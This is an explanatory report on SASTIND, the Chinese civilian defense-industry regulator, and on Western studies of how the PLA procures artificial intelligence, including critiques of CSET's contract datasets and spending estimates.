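# Western analyses of SASTIND and the defense industry in Chinese military AI

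## What is SASTIND, and where does it stand between the PLA and its suppliers?

The State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND) is the civilian agency that regulates China's defense industry, which designs and builds weapons for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). SASTIND appears in Western studies of how the PLA acquires artificial intelligence, many of which come from two Washington research groups, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). SASTIND neither buys nor builds weapons, so readers need to know who in the Chinese system does each to follow those studies.

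### From COSTIND to SASTIND

SASTIND's predecessor was the Commission for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense, or COSTIND. Kan (1997), in *China*, a report for the US Congress, described COSTIND as a high-level PLA organization. Wikipedia's article *Commission for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense* traces it to a merger in August 1982 of several offices, one of which had answered to the State Council (China's cabinet) and another to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party and state body that commands the PLA. According to the same article, the government split COSTIND in 1998 into the PLA's General Armament Department and a new civilian commission, which kept the old name. In March 2008 it merged the civilian commission into the newly formed MIIT and renamed it SASTIND. In older literature, "COSTIND" therefore means a military organization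 before 1998 and a civilian one afterwards, and SASTIND descends from the civilian one.

China's State Council describes SASTIND as the "administrative and regulatory agency" for defense science, technology and industry, with responsibilities in six fields: nuclear weapons, space, aviation, armaments, shipbuilding and electronics. SASTIND also handles cooperation with other countries on nuclear power and space. The State Council says the agency's top priority is ensuring material supplies for the army. This means SASTIND has to keep the industry able to deliver, not that it buys the supplies itself. AI is not one of the six fields. Electronics is the closest, but a young company that writes image-recognition software may not see itself as part of any of them.

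### Who buys

The PLA buys its own weapons. Tai Ming Cheung, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote the standard account of the system. *Keeping Up with the Jundui* (Cheung 2019; *jundui* is Chinese for armed forces) explains that the General Armament Department ran weapons development and purchasing until the end of 2015 and favored the ground forces. Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, then reorganized it into the Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission, which he gave "centralized unified management" of armaments.

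The army, navy and other services run their own acquisition programs under central rules, according to *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?* (Liao and Arostegui 2026). Each service also has military representative offices, whose staff supervise contracts, production and after-sales support at the suppliers. *Assessing the PRC Military Munitions System* (Smith 2026), a study for the Heritage Foundation, describes a similar structure. The Equipment Development Department sets policy and standards and oversees testing and acceptance across the services, while each service has an equipment department for its own platforms. Smith nevertheless treats the central department as a single point of failure with no backup in the services. That conclusion fits poorly with Smith's own description of the service departments. For small software purchases,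 the services' own buyers probably matter more than the central department.

### What SASTIND controls

SASTIND influences what the PLA eventually buys at an earlier stage, through plans, research money and permissions. It issues the defense industry's five-year plans. Smith cites the plan for 2021–2025, which stresses reducing dependence on imported semiconductors and guidance modules. According to Cheung, funding for defense research and development comes mainly from parts of the central government budget outside the official defense budget, most notably the funds that go to SASTIND.

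SASTIND also licenses weapons research and production. Article 5 of the *Regulations on the Administration of Weapons and Equipment Research and Production Licensing* (2008) puts the State Council's defense-industry department, which is SASTIND, in charge of supervising these licenses nationwide. Provincial defense-industry offices do the same within their territory. The article also gives the PLA's General Armament Department a part in this supervision, which is the most regulatory of SASTIND's tasks.

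How much these powers matter depends on the supplier. The largest suppliers are the defense conglomerates, state-owned groups such as China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) and China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC). The industry was already divided by sector under Mao, when numbered "machine-building" ministries each ran one branch of weapons production, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Sweeping U.S. Lists Seek to Restrict Trade and Investment*. Cheung counts ten conglomerates across six sectors in the mid-2010s, with one or two controlling each sector, and nine by mid-2018, after a merger in the nuclear industry. Liao and Arostegui still write of ten in 2026. The lack of rivals matters more than the exact number. In Cheung's account, the PLA typically gave major weapons contracts to a single supplier without competition, and a contract for a complex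 weapon could be only a page or two long.

The state, not SASTIND, owns these companies, and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission acts as its shareholder. But SASTIND has a say over changes that affect military capacity. Under a Chinese policy on private capital in the defense industry, translated by CSET, a conglomerate that brings in private investors follows the shareholder commission's rules, but SASTIND and the PLA must give their opinion if the restructuring affects weapons research or production. Cheung reports that SASTIND began to let defense firms raise capital against military assets in 2013, and that a shipbuilding conglomerate sold shares worth 8.5 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) to ten Chinese investors that September to acquire facilities for building warships. SASTIND also drafted 31 policies for restructuring the conglomerates' research institutes,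 on matters from staffing to secrecy, and the drafts went to the conglomerates for comment.

The regulator probably can't simply give these companies orders. Liao and Arostegui point out that the companies' executives hold vice-ministerial rank in the party-state hierarchy, which gives them influence over the authorities that buy from them. Cheung writes that strong vested interests oppose any major change in the old command system.

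The Seven Sons of National Defense are seven universities with close ties to the defense industry: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University. MIIT administers them. SASTIND is part of MIIT but does not run the universities itself, and it influences their laboratories largely through research grants.

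Beijing Institute of Technology's *国防科工局科研项目* (2022), a guide to SASTIND research projects, describes how the agency awards and supervises grants. The university's research office collects suggestions for topics and sends them to SASTIND, which deliberates and publishes a call for proposals. Researchers apply through the university. SASTIND has evaluators review the proposals, chooses the winners, and then reviews a detailed task statement for each project. Each project then requires yearly plans and progress reports, followed by an audit and a technical test before SASTIND accepts the work. The agency therefore controls the research from the call to the final inspection, although the people who will do the research help suggest topics. The programs in the guide include basic defense research, space research, propulsion, explosives and the reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel. None has AI in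 its name, though an AI project could presumably be funded under basic research.

The remaining suppliers, which include civilian universities and companies outside the conglomerates, are the furthest from SASTIND. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a CSET study of PLA contracts, calls a company a "nontraditional vendor" if it does not report being state-owned. This definition relies on companies' own disclosures, and the study warns that many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. SASTIND does not own or administer these vendors. Its clearest formal power over them is licensing, when their work requires a license.

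### An illustration: target-recognition software for a drone

This invented case shows where SASTIND would and would not be involved. Suppose the PLA Air Force wants software to pick out vehicles in drone video. Such a product is plausible, since The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the PLA is testing AI for finding targets on land, at sea and in space.

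The Air Force writes the requirement for the software and may publish it, as the PLA does with many such requests. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of these from 2023 and 2024. SASTIND has no part in this step. Its five-year plan may have encouraged the industry to work on the underlying technology, but the plan is not a purchase order for the software.

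Suppose the recognition method began some years earlier in a laboratory at one of the Seven Sons. If a SASTIND grant paid for that work, the agency chose the project, followed its progress and tested the result. A company could also have developed the method with its own money for a civilian use such as traffic cameras, in which case SASTIND would have had no role.

Next the Air Force chooses a supplier. Cheung found competitive bidding only for noncombat equipment such as logistics supplies, but Liao and Arostegui describe official online platforms that the PLA has since introduced to widen competition. A CETC institute might bid against a university and a private firm. SASTIND does not pick the winner, but it may already have narrowed the field, because bidders without a required license are excluded. It is less clear whether this software would require one. The licensing rules cover weapons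 research and production, and Article 5 specifies who supervises the licenses but not whether image-recognition code counts as part of a weapon.

Once the contract is signed, the Air Force's military representatives oversee the work. By 2022, roughly 80 percent of these representatives were civilians on military contracts, according to Liao and Arostegui, who consider the system weakest inside private firms. The Air Force then tests the software against PLA standards, accepts it and installs it on the drone. SASTIND takes no part in these steps unless it inspects the supplier's license.

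The PLA's purchase records for a drone's software could thus look the same whether SASTIND had funded the software or had no involvement in it. The CSET researchers extracted the contract value, bids, bidders and winner from the PLA's award notices, which are published records of who won a contract. None of those fields would show a grant that SASTIND had made five years earlier.

### Intelligentized warfare and military-civil fusion

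Western analyses often use two Chinese terms. "Intelligentized warfare" is the PLA's term for warfare that relies on AI and autonomous systems. "Intelligentization" is the process of preparing for it. McFaul and colleagues define intelligentization as developing AI and other emerging technologies for use in future conflicts, and report that Xi has pressed the PLA to speed it up.

Military-civil fusion is China's strategy of joining its civilian and defense economies so that each strengthens the other, which is why the illustration includes a traffic-camera company. McFaul and colleagues begin its history with Deng Xiaoping, who introduced "civil-military integration" in 1978. Deng wanted arms makers to produce civilian goods too, both to help the economy and to make the arms makers more efficient. Under Xi, the emphasis has shifted to bringing civilian technology and civilian competitors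 into defense.

*China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, finds the first authoritative use of the newer term, "fusion," in Hu Jintao's report to the 2007 Communist Party congress. Cheung, by contrast, presents "fusion" as Xi's new label for a policy that had disappointed under Hu. The two accounts are compatible if Hu introduced the phrase and Xi made it the name of a program. Cheung attributes the policy's failure under Hu to poor coordination among the top bodies, a lack of common technical standards between military and civilian industry, and weak protection of intellectual property.

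Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015. In January 2017 the leadership set up a central commission to direct it, with Xi as chair and Premier Li Keqiang as a vice chair. That put the policy far above SASTIND's level. The same year, the Central Military Commission's science and technology body and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued a plan for joint civilian and military research in fields including AI. SASTIND was one of several participants in fusion, and at least in 2016 it had its own yearly action plan for integrating the defense industry with the civilian economy.

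Beijing now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less in public. Singer (2021), in *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, observed that it had "all but disappeared from official documents" even as the policies behind it grew stronger. McFaul and colleagues agree that the goals have stayed the same and say the reasons for the quieter language are unclear. According to Liao and Arostegui, fusion now falls under "national strategic integration", and a draft law on it has circulated since 2018 but has not been published.

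## What do Western analysts say SASTIND itself does for military AI?

Western analysts say SASTIND makes policy for the defense industry, jointly supervises universities and oversees laboratories. They seldom connect it to a particular AI project. Most of the organizations they name as running military AI programs belong to the PLA.

### Policies and rules

Elsa Kania, who studies Chinese military technology at CNAS, listed several of SASTIND's actions in her April 2023 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania, 2023) cites a 2016 SASTIND directive on collaborative innovation in the defense industry. The directive called for national defense laboratories and industry innovation centers, with military-civil fusion as a core feature.

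Kania does not link this directive to AI. A laboratory founded under it could work on AI, but also on engines or explosives. When she describes the emerging technologies in fusion policy, she instead cites the 2017 plan for joint civilian and military research, which SASTIND did not issue. That plan covered intelligent unmanned systems and brain-inspired intelligence.

Kania also credits SASTIND with a series of "special action plans" for fusion, and her endnotes cite the one for 2017. The plans show that the agency gave the industry tasks, but not what came of them. She writes that it is hard to tell how well the many bodies involved in fusion coordinate.

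In July 2022 SASTIND and the PLA's Equipment Development Department issued rules on integrity in the military industry and began a joint inspection. Kania reads this as a response to corruption that the push for military-civil fusion had probably encouraged. The rules would matter to AI suppliers, but no more than to other military suppliers such as shipyards.

Kania's testimony links SASTIND to the software industry most closely in an endnote, which cites an April 2018 news report that the agency's information center had signed a cooperation agreement with 360 Enterprise Security, a cybersecurity company. She uses the report to support a point about the security firm Qihoo 360's work for the military, not about AI.

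Licensing may affect AI companies more than any of these policies. Kania cites an estimate that only about 1,000 private companies held the weapons research and production license in 2016, and she says approvals were slow and expensive. SASTIND supervises that license, although she doesn't mention the agency in this passage. The estimate is ten years old and covers every kind of weapons work, so it doesn't show how many AI companies the requirement kept out.

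### Universities

Other analysts have mapped the institutions around the defense industry. In 2019, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) launched the China Defence Universities Tracker, a public database that rates the risk of working with more than 150 Chinese research institutions. ASPI based the ratings mainly on Chinese-language sources about the institutions' military and security ties. In August 2025, it announced that it would publish an update.

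ASPI's risk ratings, which apply to whole institutions, are an uneven guide to which universities do AI work for the PLA. McFaul and colleagues compared ASPI's tracker with the 51 universities that won at least two AI-related contracts in their data. ASPI had rated 29 of them "high" or "very high" risk and 14 "medium" or "low", and the other eight had no entry. East China Normal University, rated "low risk", won five of the contracts. Beijing University of Technology, which is not in the tracker, won three, including one for a prototype that helps swarms of unmanned vehicles navigate together.

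The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party gives more weight to SASTIND's own role. Its September 2025 report, *Fox in the Henhouse*, examines research funded by the US Defense Department that involved Chinese partners. The committee treats the universities that SASTIND "co-administers" as part of China's defense research and industrial base.

Co-administration means that SASTIND shares responsibility for a university with the university's main supervisor, typically the Ministry of Education or a provincial government. The Chinese term, *gongjian*, translates as "joint construction". SASTIND usually agrees to help build up the university's defense-related teaching and research, while the main supervisor continues to run it. This gives SASTIND a way to direct money and priorities to the university. Co-administration does not prove that the agency chose or paid for any particular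 project, or that the PLA received the results.

The committee's first example is a 2025 paper on Markov decision processes by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Beihang University and two American universities. These processes are mathematical models of situations in which each choice changes the odds for the next one, and engineers use them for many purposes, from managing warehouse stock to steering robots. The US Navy funded the work under a grant for planning the missions of autonomous swarms. The committee points out that SASTIND co-administers Shanghai Jiao Tong and that the methods could serve autonomous weapons or electronic warfare. But it names only the US Navy, the US Army and NASA as funders, and in its account SASTIND's only connection to the paper is that it helps supervise one author's employer.

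The committee found about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Defense Department support and had Chinese collaborators. Just over half, roughly 700, involved China's defense research and industrial base. That category includes PLA bodies, the Seven Sons, the conglomerates, defense laboratories and the security services as well as the co-administered universities, so the 700 papers are not a count of SASTIND's connections. Many of them also concern alloys or optical devices rather than AI.

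The PLA's contracts provide stronger evidence that Shanghai Jiao Tong works on military AI. *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* (Chin 2025) describes a study that the university's researchers published in January 2024 on automated "kill webs", networks that would assign weapons to targets and adjust as a naval battle changed. Six days later the military announced that the university had won a contract to develop the idea. It was the seventh of 14 public AI-related defense contracts that Chin counts for the university in 2023 and 2024. McFaul and colleagues count 15.

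As with any PLA contract, these awards can't show whether SASTIND supported the earlier research. McFaul and colleagues classify Shanghai Jiao Tong as a civilian university and attribute its defense connections to its agreements with state-owned aircraft and shipbuilding groups and its president's support for military-civil fusion. Their label and the committee's can both be right, since a university can answer mainly to a civilian ministry and still have a defense agency as its second supervisor.

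### Laboratories

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says that SASTIND oversees a welding laboratory at Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, and that the laboratory's research serves crewed spaceflight, aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines. Its work closest to AI is "intelligent welding" in extreme environments.

The committee's clearest example of SASTIND overseeing a laboratory has little to do with AI. The committee also discusses Peng Cheng Laboratory, its clearest example of an AI laboratory, which runs a large AI supercomputer and trains people for attack and defense in cyberspace. In that case study, the committee lists partners including defense conglomerates, universities and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, but doesn't mention SASTIND.

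The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute has published the widest survey of China's defense laboratories. It released an overview of the country's state laboratories in 2022 and a directory of the top defense laboratories in early 2023. *China's Defense S&T Key Lab System* (2025) updates that directory and expands it from 56 laboratories to 98. China created this class of laboratory in 1991 for what it considers its most critical military research. The profiles cover each laboratory's research, funding, staff and partners, but the institute says it does not judge how much progress the laboratories have made. A laboratory's inclusion in the directory also does not show that it works on AI.

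The institute also found that university laboratories tend to publish more about themselves than state-owned companies' laboratories do, and that the military's own laboratories publish the least. Public sources therefore give a clearer view of the civilian side of defense research, where SASTIND has its influence, than of the PLA's side. Any resulting bias probably makes SASTIND look more important than it is, yet the agency still rarely appears in accounts of AI work.

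### The PLA's own AI organizations

Kania's earlier work places leadership of military AI within the armed forces. In *Battlefield Singularity*, an early study of the PLA's plans for AI, Kania (2017) stressed the role of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, which guides defense research, and the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research institute. She returned to both bodies in testimony in June 2019. The two accounts describe the first years after Xi reorganized the PLA, so they can't establish who leads in 2026.

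Her 2023 testimony describes the work of the PLA's organizations in more detail. The Academy of Military Science set up an institute for defense innovation with separate centers for AI and unmanned systems, and it recruited a growing number of civilians to work there. ASPI recorded the same research interests, according to a copy of its tracker's data in *china defence universities*, hosted by the Luxembourg cybersecurity center CIRCL. In 2017, the Science and Technology Commission created a rapid-response group to find commercial technology for the military. The group began in Shenzhen and later opened units in Dalian, Chongqing and Shaanxi. Its projects included drone swarms.

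The PLA also held contests. In one that Kania describes, the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, tested AI that detects and recognizes objects in images. She notes that such software could help automate targeting. In 2020 the Equipment Development Department organized a contest on an AI wargaming platform, where entrants developed algorithms for joint operations. The army and navy held their own competitions for unmanned ground vehicles and boats. Kania does not name SASTIND as an organizer of any of these contests.

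This is reasonable evidence of who sponsored military AI in those years, but weaker evidence of who produced results. A contest or a new research center may lead to nothing, and Kania finds the outcomes hard to evaluate.

More recent studies describe a system with more control from the top. In December 2025, the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation at the University of California called the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body that dates from 2023, a return to the centralized, party-led management of the Cold War (IGCC 2025). The commission's creation shows that the party has tightened its hold over the ministries, including the one SASTIND belongs to. But because the commission covers science and technology in general, its creation doesn't show which office decides on an AI program for the PLA.

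The US research organization RAND (2026) studied the PLA's use of AI by reviewing statements by senior officers and more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-affiliated journals. These sources are good evidence of what the PLA wants from AI and what worries it, but poor evidence of what a civilian regulator like SASTIND does, because military authors write mainly about military problems.

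### Why CSET's study of contracts leaves SASTIND out

McFaul and colleagues do not mention SASTIND in the main text or appendices of their 2025 report, the largest public study of who supplies the PLA with AI. They correctly describe the Seven Sons as universities that MIIT oversees, but this description omits SASTIND, which is part of MIIT.

Award notices list buyers, bidders and winners, not regulators or earlier funders, so their method would reveal little about SASTIND even if it mattered a great deal to military AI. The silence could therefore mean that SASTIND matters little, or only that the notices don't record its role. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier study (2021), had the same limitation because it also relied on public PLA contracts, from April to November 2020.

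The method does not fully explain SASTIND's absence, though. McFaul and colleagues also discuss the history of fusion and the reforms meant to let civilian companies compete for defense work, and the agency that supervises weapons licenses would have fitted naturally there. Its absence suggests that they did not need SASTIND to explain their findings, which is weak evidence that its role is limited. It is little help in judging SASTIND's role in research grants.

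### SASTIND in US law

US law is more definite about SASTIND's significance than most of the analysts are. Section 1260H of the 2021 defense authorization act requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. These can include "military-civil fusion contributors" to China's defense industry, and one criterion for that label is receiving assistance or guidance from SASTIND.

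This test depends on a company's relationship with SASTIND, not on its products, so a company that makes ship engines with SASTIND's help could meet it without doing any work on AI. The word "guidance" could also apply very broadly, since SASTIND issues five-year plans for the whole defense industry. However, a young company could sell target-recognition software directly to the PLA without a SASTIND grant or license, and the Pentagon would then need another ground to list it.

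Listing also has limited effects on research. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party complained in 2025 that the Pentagon did not forbid the scientists it funds to do fundamental research with listed entities or to work with the universities that SASTIND co-administers.

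## What do CSET's procurement studies show about who supplies the PLA's AI?

The US government has to identify the companies that sell AI to the PLA before it can list them. CSET's researchers looked for these companies in Chinese procurement notices from 2020, and later in notices from 2023 and 2024. They found many small private companies in both sets. In the later set, they found that state-owned firms earned far more per contract.

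### The contracts of 2020

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, starts from 66,207 records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies published between the end of March and the beginning of December 2020. Most of these records are requests for bids, price inquiries and corrections to earlier notices, rather than contracts. The authors kept the 18,354 public notices that announced an equipment award, for items ranging from toilet seats to combat drones.

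They then searched the contract names for 14 terms, such as "algorithm", "unmanned" and "learning", and got 523 hits. Many had nothing to do with AI. "Learning", for example, also turned up contracts for military education. The authors reviewed the hits by hand and kept 343, or 1.9 percent of the public awards. They were fairly generous, keeping off-the-shelf drones and "intelligent" power distribution, and they concede that it is unclear whether the vehicles sold as "intelligent" use machine learning. But the search would miss a missile with AI guidance if the contract's name contained none of the 14 terms.

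The largest buyer was CASC, the space and missile conglomerate, with 82 contracts. The Strategic Support Force, then the PLA's branch for space, cyber and information warfare, placed 65, the Ground Force 58 and the Navy 51. Conglomerates and their institutes together placed at least 98 of the 343 contracts. Fedasiuk and colleagues call all 343 "PLA contracts", but a company that sold a sensor to CASC may never have dealt with the armed forces. Including the conglomerates' orders is still useful because it reveals some of their subcontractors.

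No supplier dominated. The notices list 273 suppliers, most of which won a single contract, and the most active, including CETC and Harbin Engineering University, won four each. CSET classed 166 suppliers as private after checking websites, job advertisements and ownership records for signs of majority ownership by a state-owned company, a university or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organization. Most of the private firms had fewer than 50 employees, and 108 were founded in 2010 or later.

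The authors write that the PLA awarded 61 percent of the AI contracts to these private firms, but 61 percent is the firms' share of the suppliers (166 of 273), as the authors' own chart shows. They do not report how many contracts the private firms won, but the possible range can be calculated. Of the 343 contracts, 331 name a supplier, and every supplier won at least one. If each of those 331 contracts went to one supplier, private firms won between 50 and 68 percent of them, so the mistake does not change the main finding.

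A company that sells an AI product to the PLA may not have developed it. A PLA university ordered an "AI clustering system" for online public opinion from an electronics wholesaler in Zhengzhou. CASC ordered intelligent sensor equipment from a Beijing company that mainly distributes American and Japanese measuring instruments. The number of private suppliers is therefore better evidence of who handles sales than of where the technology comes from.

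Only 22 of the 273 suppliers, or 8 percent, appeared on the US export-control and sanctions lists that CSET checked. The PLA also obtained chips through intermediaries. CSET's *Silicon Twist*, which reuses the 2020 records, found 24 public contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all American designs. That count is probably low because, according to CSET, the PLA often buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which buy American chips themselves.

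### The $1.6 billion estimate

Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They began with China's official defense budget for 2021, $209 billion. In 2017, the last year with a published breakdown, equipment took 41 percent of the budget. If that share had not changed, the PLA spent about $86 billion on equipment in 2021. The authors then multiplied this by the share of public awards that concerned AI:

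$209 billion × 0.41 × 0.019 ≈ $1.6 billion

The contracts add up to far less than the estimate. Only 205 of the 343 had a listed price, and those totaled about $49 million, or roughly $240,000 each. (An endnote gives the total as 3.5 billion yuan, which must be a slip for about 350 million.) If the other contracts were worth the same on average, all 343 came to about $82 million over eight months, or $123 million a year, about one-thirteenth of the estimate.

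The difference comes from treating AI's share of the contracts as its share of the money. That works only if the average AI contract costs as much as the average equipment purchase, including warships and fighter aircraft. The most expensive AI contract in the data cost $3 million, so this method may well overstate spending on AI.

The result also depends on which contracts the percentage covers. The 1.9 percent includes purchases by conglomerates such as CASC, and the PLA's equipment budget does not pay for those purchases directly. Of the 3,726 contracts that the PLA's five service branches awarded, 188, or 5 percent, concerned AI. Using 5 percent in the same calculation gives $4.3 billion.

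Fedasiuk and colleagues nevertheless call $1.6 billion a floor, because the PLA probably spends much of its AI money on research and development, which purchases of finished equipment do not capture, and because its most expensive AI projects are probably classified. These are good reasons to think that the PLA spends more than the public contracts show. But the $1.6 billion estimate still depends on the assumption about contracts and money, so it is a guess at the order of magnitude, and the true figure could be lower. The only strict floor is the $49 million in priced contracts.

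*Harnessed Lightning* says the PLA's AI spending is probably on par with that of the US military. It combines its minimum estimate of PLA spending on AI equipment with an earlier CSET maximum of $2.7 billion for Chinese defense-related AI research in 2018, although equipment and research are different kinds of spending. For the United States, it cites estimates of $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI in 2020, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Since the Chinese data include autonomous systems, the comparable American range is the combined $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, which means the United States probably spent more.

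### The contracts of 2023 and 2024

For their 2025 study, McFaul and colleagues assembled 2,857 AI-related award notices. They selected candidates by keyword, then classified each one twice, once with a longer keyword list and once with an OpenAI language model. When the two results disagreed, a person decided. Their definition covers anything that may involve developing or using AI, including data collection and processing. Words such as "data" and "server" in a title counted toward an AI label. Some of these contracts may therefore be for ordinary information technology.

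The notices name 1,560 winners. CSET researched the 338 that had won at least two contracts and sorted them into three groups. The table shows how these suppliers did. Its number of contracts for state-owned firms is an estimate based on the contracts' total value, their average value and the share without a price.

| Group | Suppliers | Contracts | Known value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
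| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned firms | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors won nearly half of these contracts but only about a quarter of their known value. State-owned firms received 63 percent of the known value, and more than half of that share went to research institutes owned by the conglomerates, which won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million. One CETC institute in Nanjing won two data-processing contracts worth a combined $6.6 million, 39 times the value of the average contract won by a nontraditional vendor. A few large awards like these can raise an average, and the paper doesn't include medians.

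The number of contracts is better for measuring how many companies the PLA deals with, and their value for identifying who gets the large jobs, though a cheap algorithm can matter more in battle than an expensive data center. More than a quarter of the notices give no price. Prices are missing most often for research institutions, at 36 percent of contracts.

CETC won 90 contracts, the most of any company. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92, though these were worth only $19.8 million. The Seven Sons together won 114. iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor to reach 20 contracts, one of which was for a speech-processing and translation system.

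iFlytek Digital is also a good example of how loose the category is. It belonged to the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and according to reports that McFaul and colleagues cite, iFlytek executives were behind the new owners. iFlytek has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other state bodies. The authors still count iFlytek Digital as nontraditional because it does not report such ties itself.

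The table leaves out 1,222 organizations that won one contract each, because the authors did not classify them. Those contracts make up 43 percent of the total. Subtracting the three groups' contracts from the $535.5 million in priced contracts leaves about $148 million for these organizations, many of which were probably small private companies. In the extreme case that all of them were nontraditional vendors, that group's known total would rise to $249 million, slightly more than the state-owned firms received. The state-owned firms' lead in total contract value is therefore less certain than it looks, and much less certain than their lead in average contract value.

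McFaul and colleagues also compared how often each group won when it bid. Nontraditional vendors and research institutions each won 61 percent of the contracts they bid on, and state-owned firms won 63 percent. The authors warn that a notice lists at most the three most competitive bidders. If ten companies bid, seven losers are missing from the data, so the real success rates are lower. The real rates could also differ between groups, for example if small companies more often finish fourth or worse.

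These rates are also limited because they cover only the 338 suppliers that had already won at least twice, while 2,229 of the 3,789 named bidders won nothing. A company that bid five times and always lost does not lower its group's rate. The rates therefore show that established winners of different kinds do about equally well, but not that a new private company has the same chance as a conglomerate.

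### Why the two studies do not form a trend

Private firms made up 61 percent of suppliers in the 2020 data, and nontraditional vendors made up 72 percent in the data for 2023 and 2024. The studies count different things, so the higher figure does not show that private companies' share grew.

Conglomerates placed more than a quarter of the AI orders in the 2020 data, while the PLA was the buyer in most of the later notices. A conglomerate buying a component may choose a different kind of supplier than a navy buying a working system would.

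The studies also identified private companies differently. Fedasiuk and colleagues looked for majority owners in business records, while McFaul and colleagues relied mainly on what companies report about themselves. A company that doesn't disclose its state owner could therefore count as private only in the later study, which would raise that study's percentage.

The 2025 study also counts a subsidiary's contracts as its parent's, so CETC and its many subsidiaries appear as one supplier. The 2021 study puts subsidiaries of state-owned companies in a separate category, which makes up a quarter of its suppliers. Merging subsidiaries with their parents lowers the number of state-owned suppliers and so raises the share of suppliers that are not state-owned.

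The cutoff probably has the opposite effect. The 2021 study includes companies with a single contract, and the 2025 study drops them from its breakdown. If most of those companies are private, as seems likely, dropping them lowers the 2025 percentage. Nobody has recalculated one dataset by the rules of the other, so the size of these effects is unknown.

The 2025 study makes one comparison over time with a consistent method. It compares May to December of 2023 with the same months of 2024, because a set of notices from January to April 2023 is missing. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, which is 20 percent, although the study gives the increase as 16 percent. Their known value rose by 12.5 percent, to $183.2 million. This suggests that the PLA bought more AI in 2024, but it may only have published more of what it bought.

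### What the PLA asked for

In their February 2026 study, Probasco and colleagues examined requests instead of awards. Requests describe the product in more detail but come too early to name a supplier. The researchers used the same method to identify more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, had a language model translate them, and read a large subset themselves. The study covers command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and leaves most requests for robots, vehicles, chips and satellites to later reports.

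CSET researchers found PLA procurement requests for AI in every domain of warfare. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for detecting American ships and submarines, making and spotting deepfakes, and recovering deleted data from phones. Many were for software to help commanders make decisions, an interest the researchers link to the PLA's low confidence in its officers.

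Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think this suggests the PLA was experimenting and building prototypes. They also think the PLA publishes such specific requests partly to attract companies from outside the traditional defense industry. That is plausible, but many of the requests barred companies that had operated for less than three years, which would exclude some of the companies the PLA may want to attract.

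The authors did not count requests by task or technique, because many requests were too vague or covered several at once. When they report an emphasis on finding ships, for example, readers have to trust the authors' impression of the documents. They also give no references for individual requests, because the requests are no longer online and they consider them sensitive. By contrast, CSET published the raw contract data behind *Harnessed Lightning*, so other researchers can check that study.

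*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by McFaul and Bresnick, describes more recent requests. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a system that would use a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to translate, answer questions and analyze flight paths. A military laboratory had asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips that May, even though US export controls cover them. McFaul and Bresnick say they found hundreds of requests made between 2023 and 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware, but they can't tell how widely the PLA uses it.

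The DeepSeek requests suggest that any list of suppliers could leave out a model's developer. DeepSeek publishes its models for others to use, so another company can win the contract and install one. The award notice would then name the installer and might not mention DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek built the most important part of the product.

### Classified programs and results in service

Classified work is the largest gap in all of these studies. In the 2020 data, about a quarter of the 66,207 records were marked confidential or secret, including more than 2,500 award notices. Fedasiuk and colleagues could see these records' titles but not their detailed fields. They think the PLA's largest programs are classified or missing from the data for some other reason. The later studies use no classified documents.

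It is hard to say how the classified contracts would change the ranking of suppliers. A larger share of them probably goes to the conglomerates and defense universities, which have long done secret work. If so, newcomers have a smaller role than the public notices suggest. But McFaul and colleagues point out that a company that does well on a public contract can gain access to nonpublic ones, so some private firms may sell the PLA more than the notices show. The notices also leave out research grants, including SASTIND's.

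None of the studies shows whether the products work. An award notice does not prove that a product was delivered, tested successfully or used by a unit. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the requests led to workable systems or how far the PLA has adopted them.

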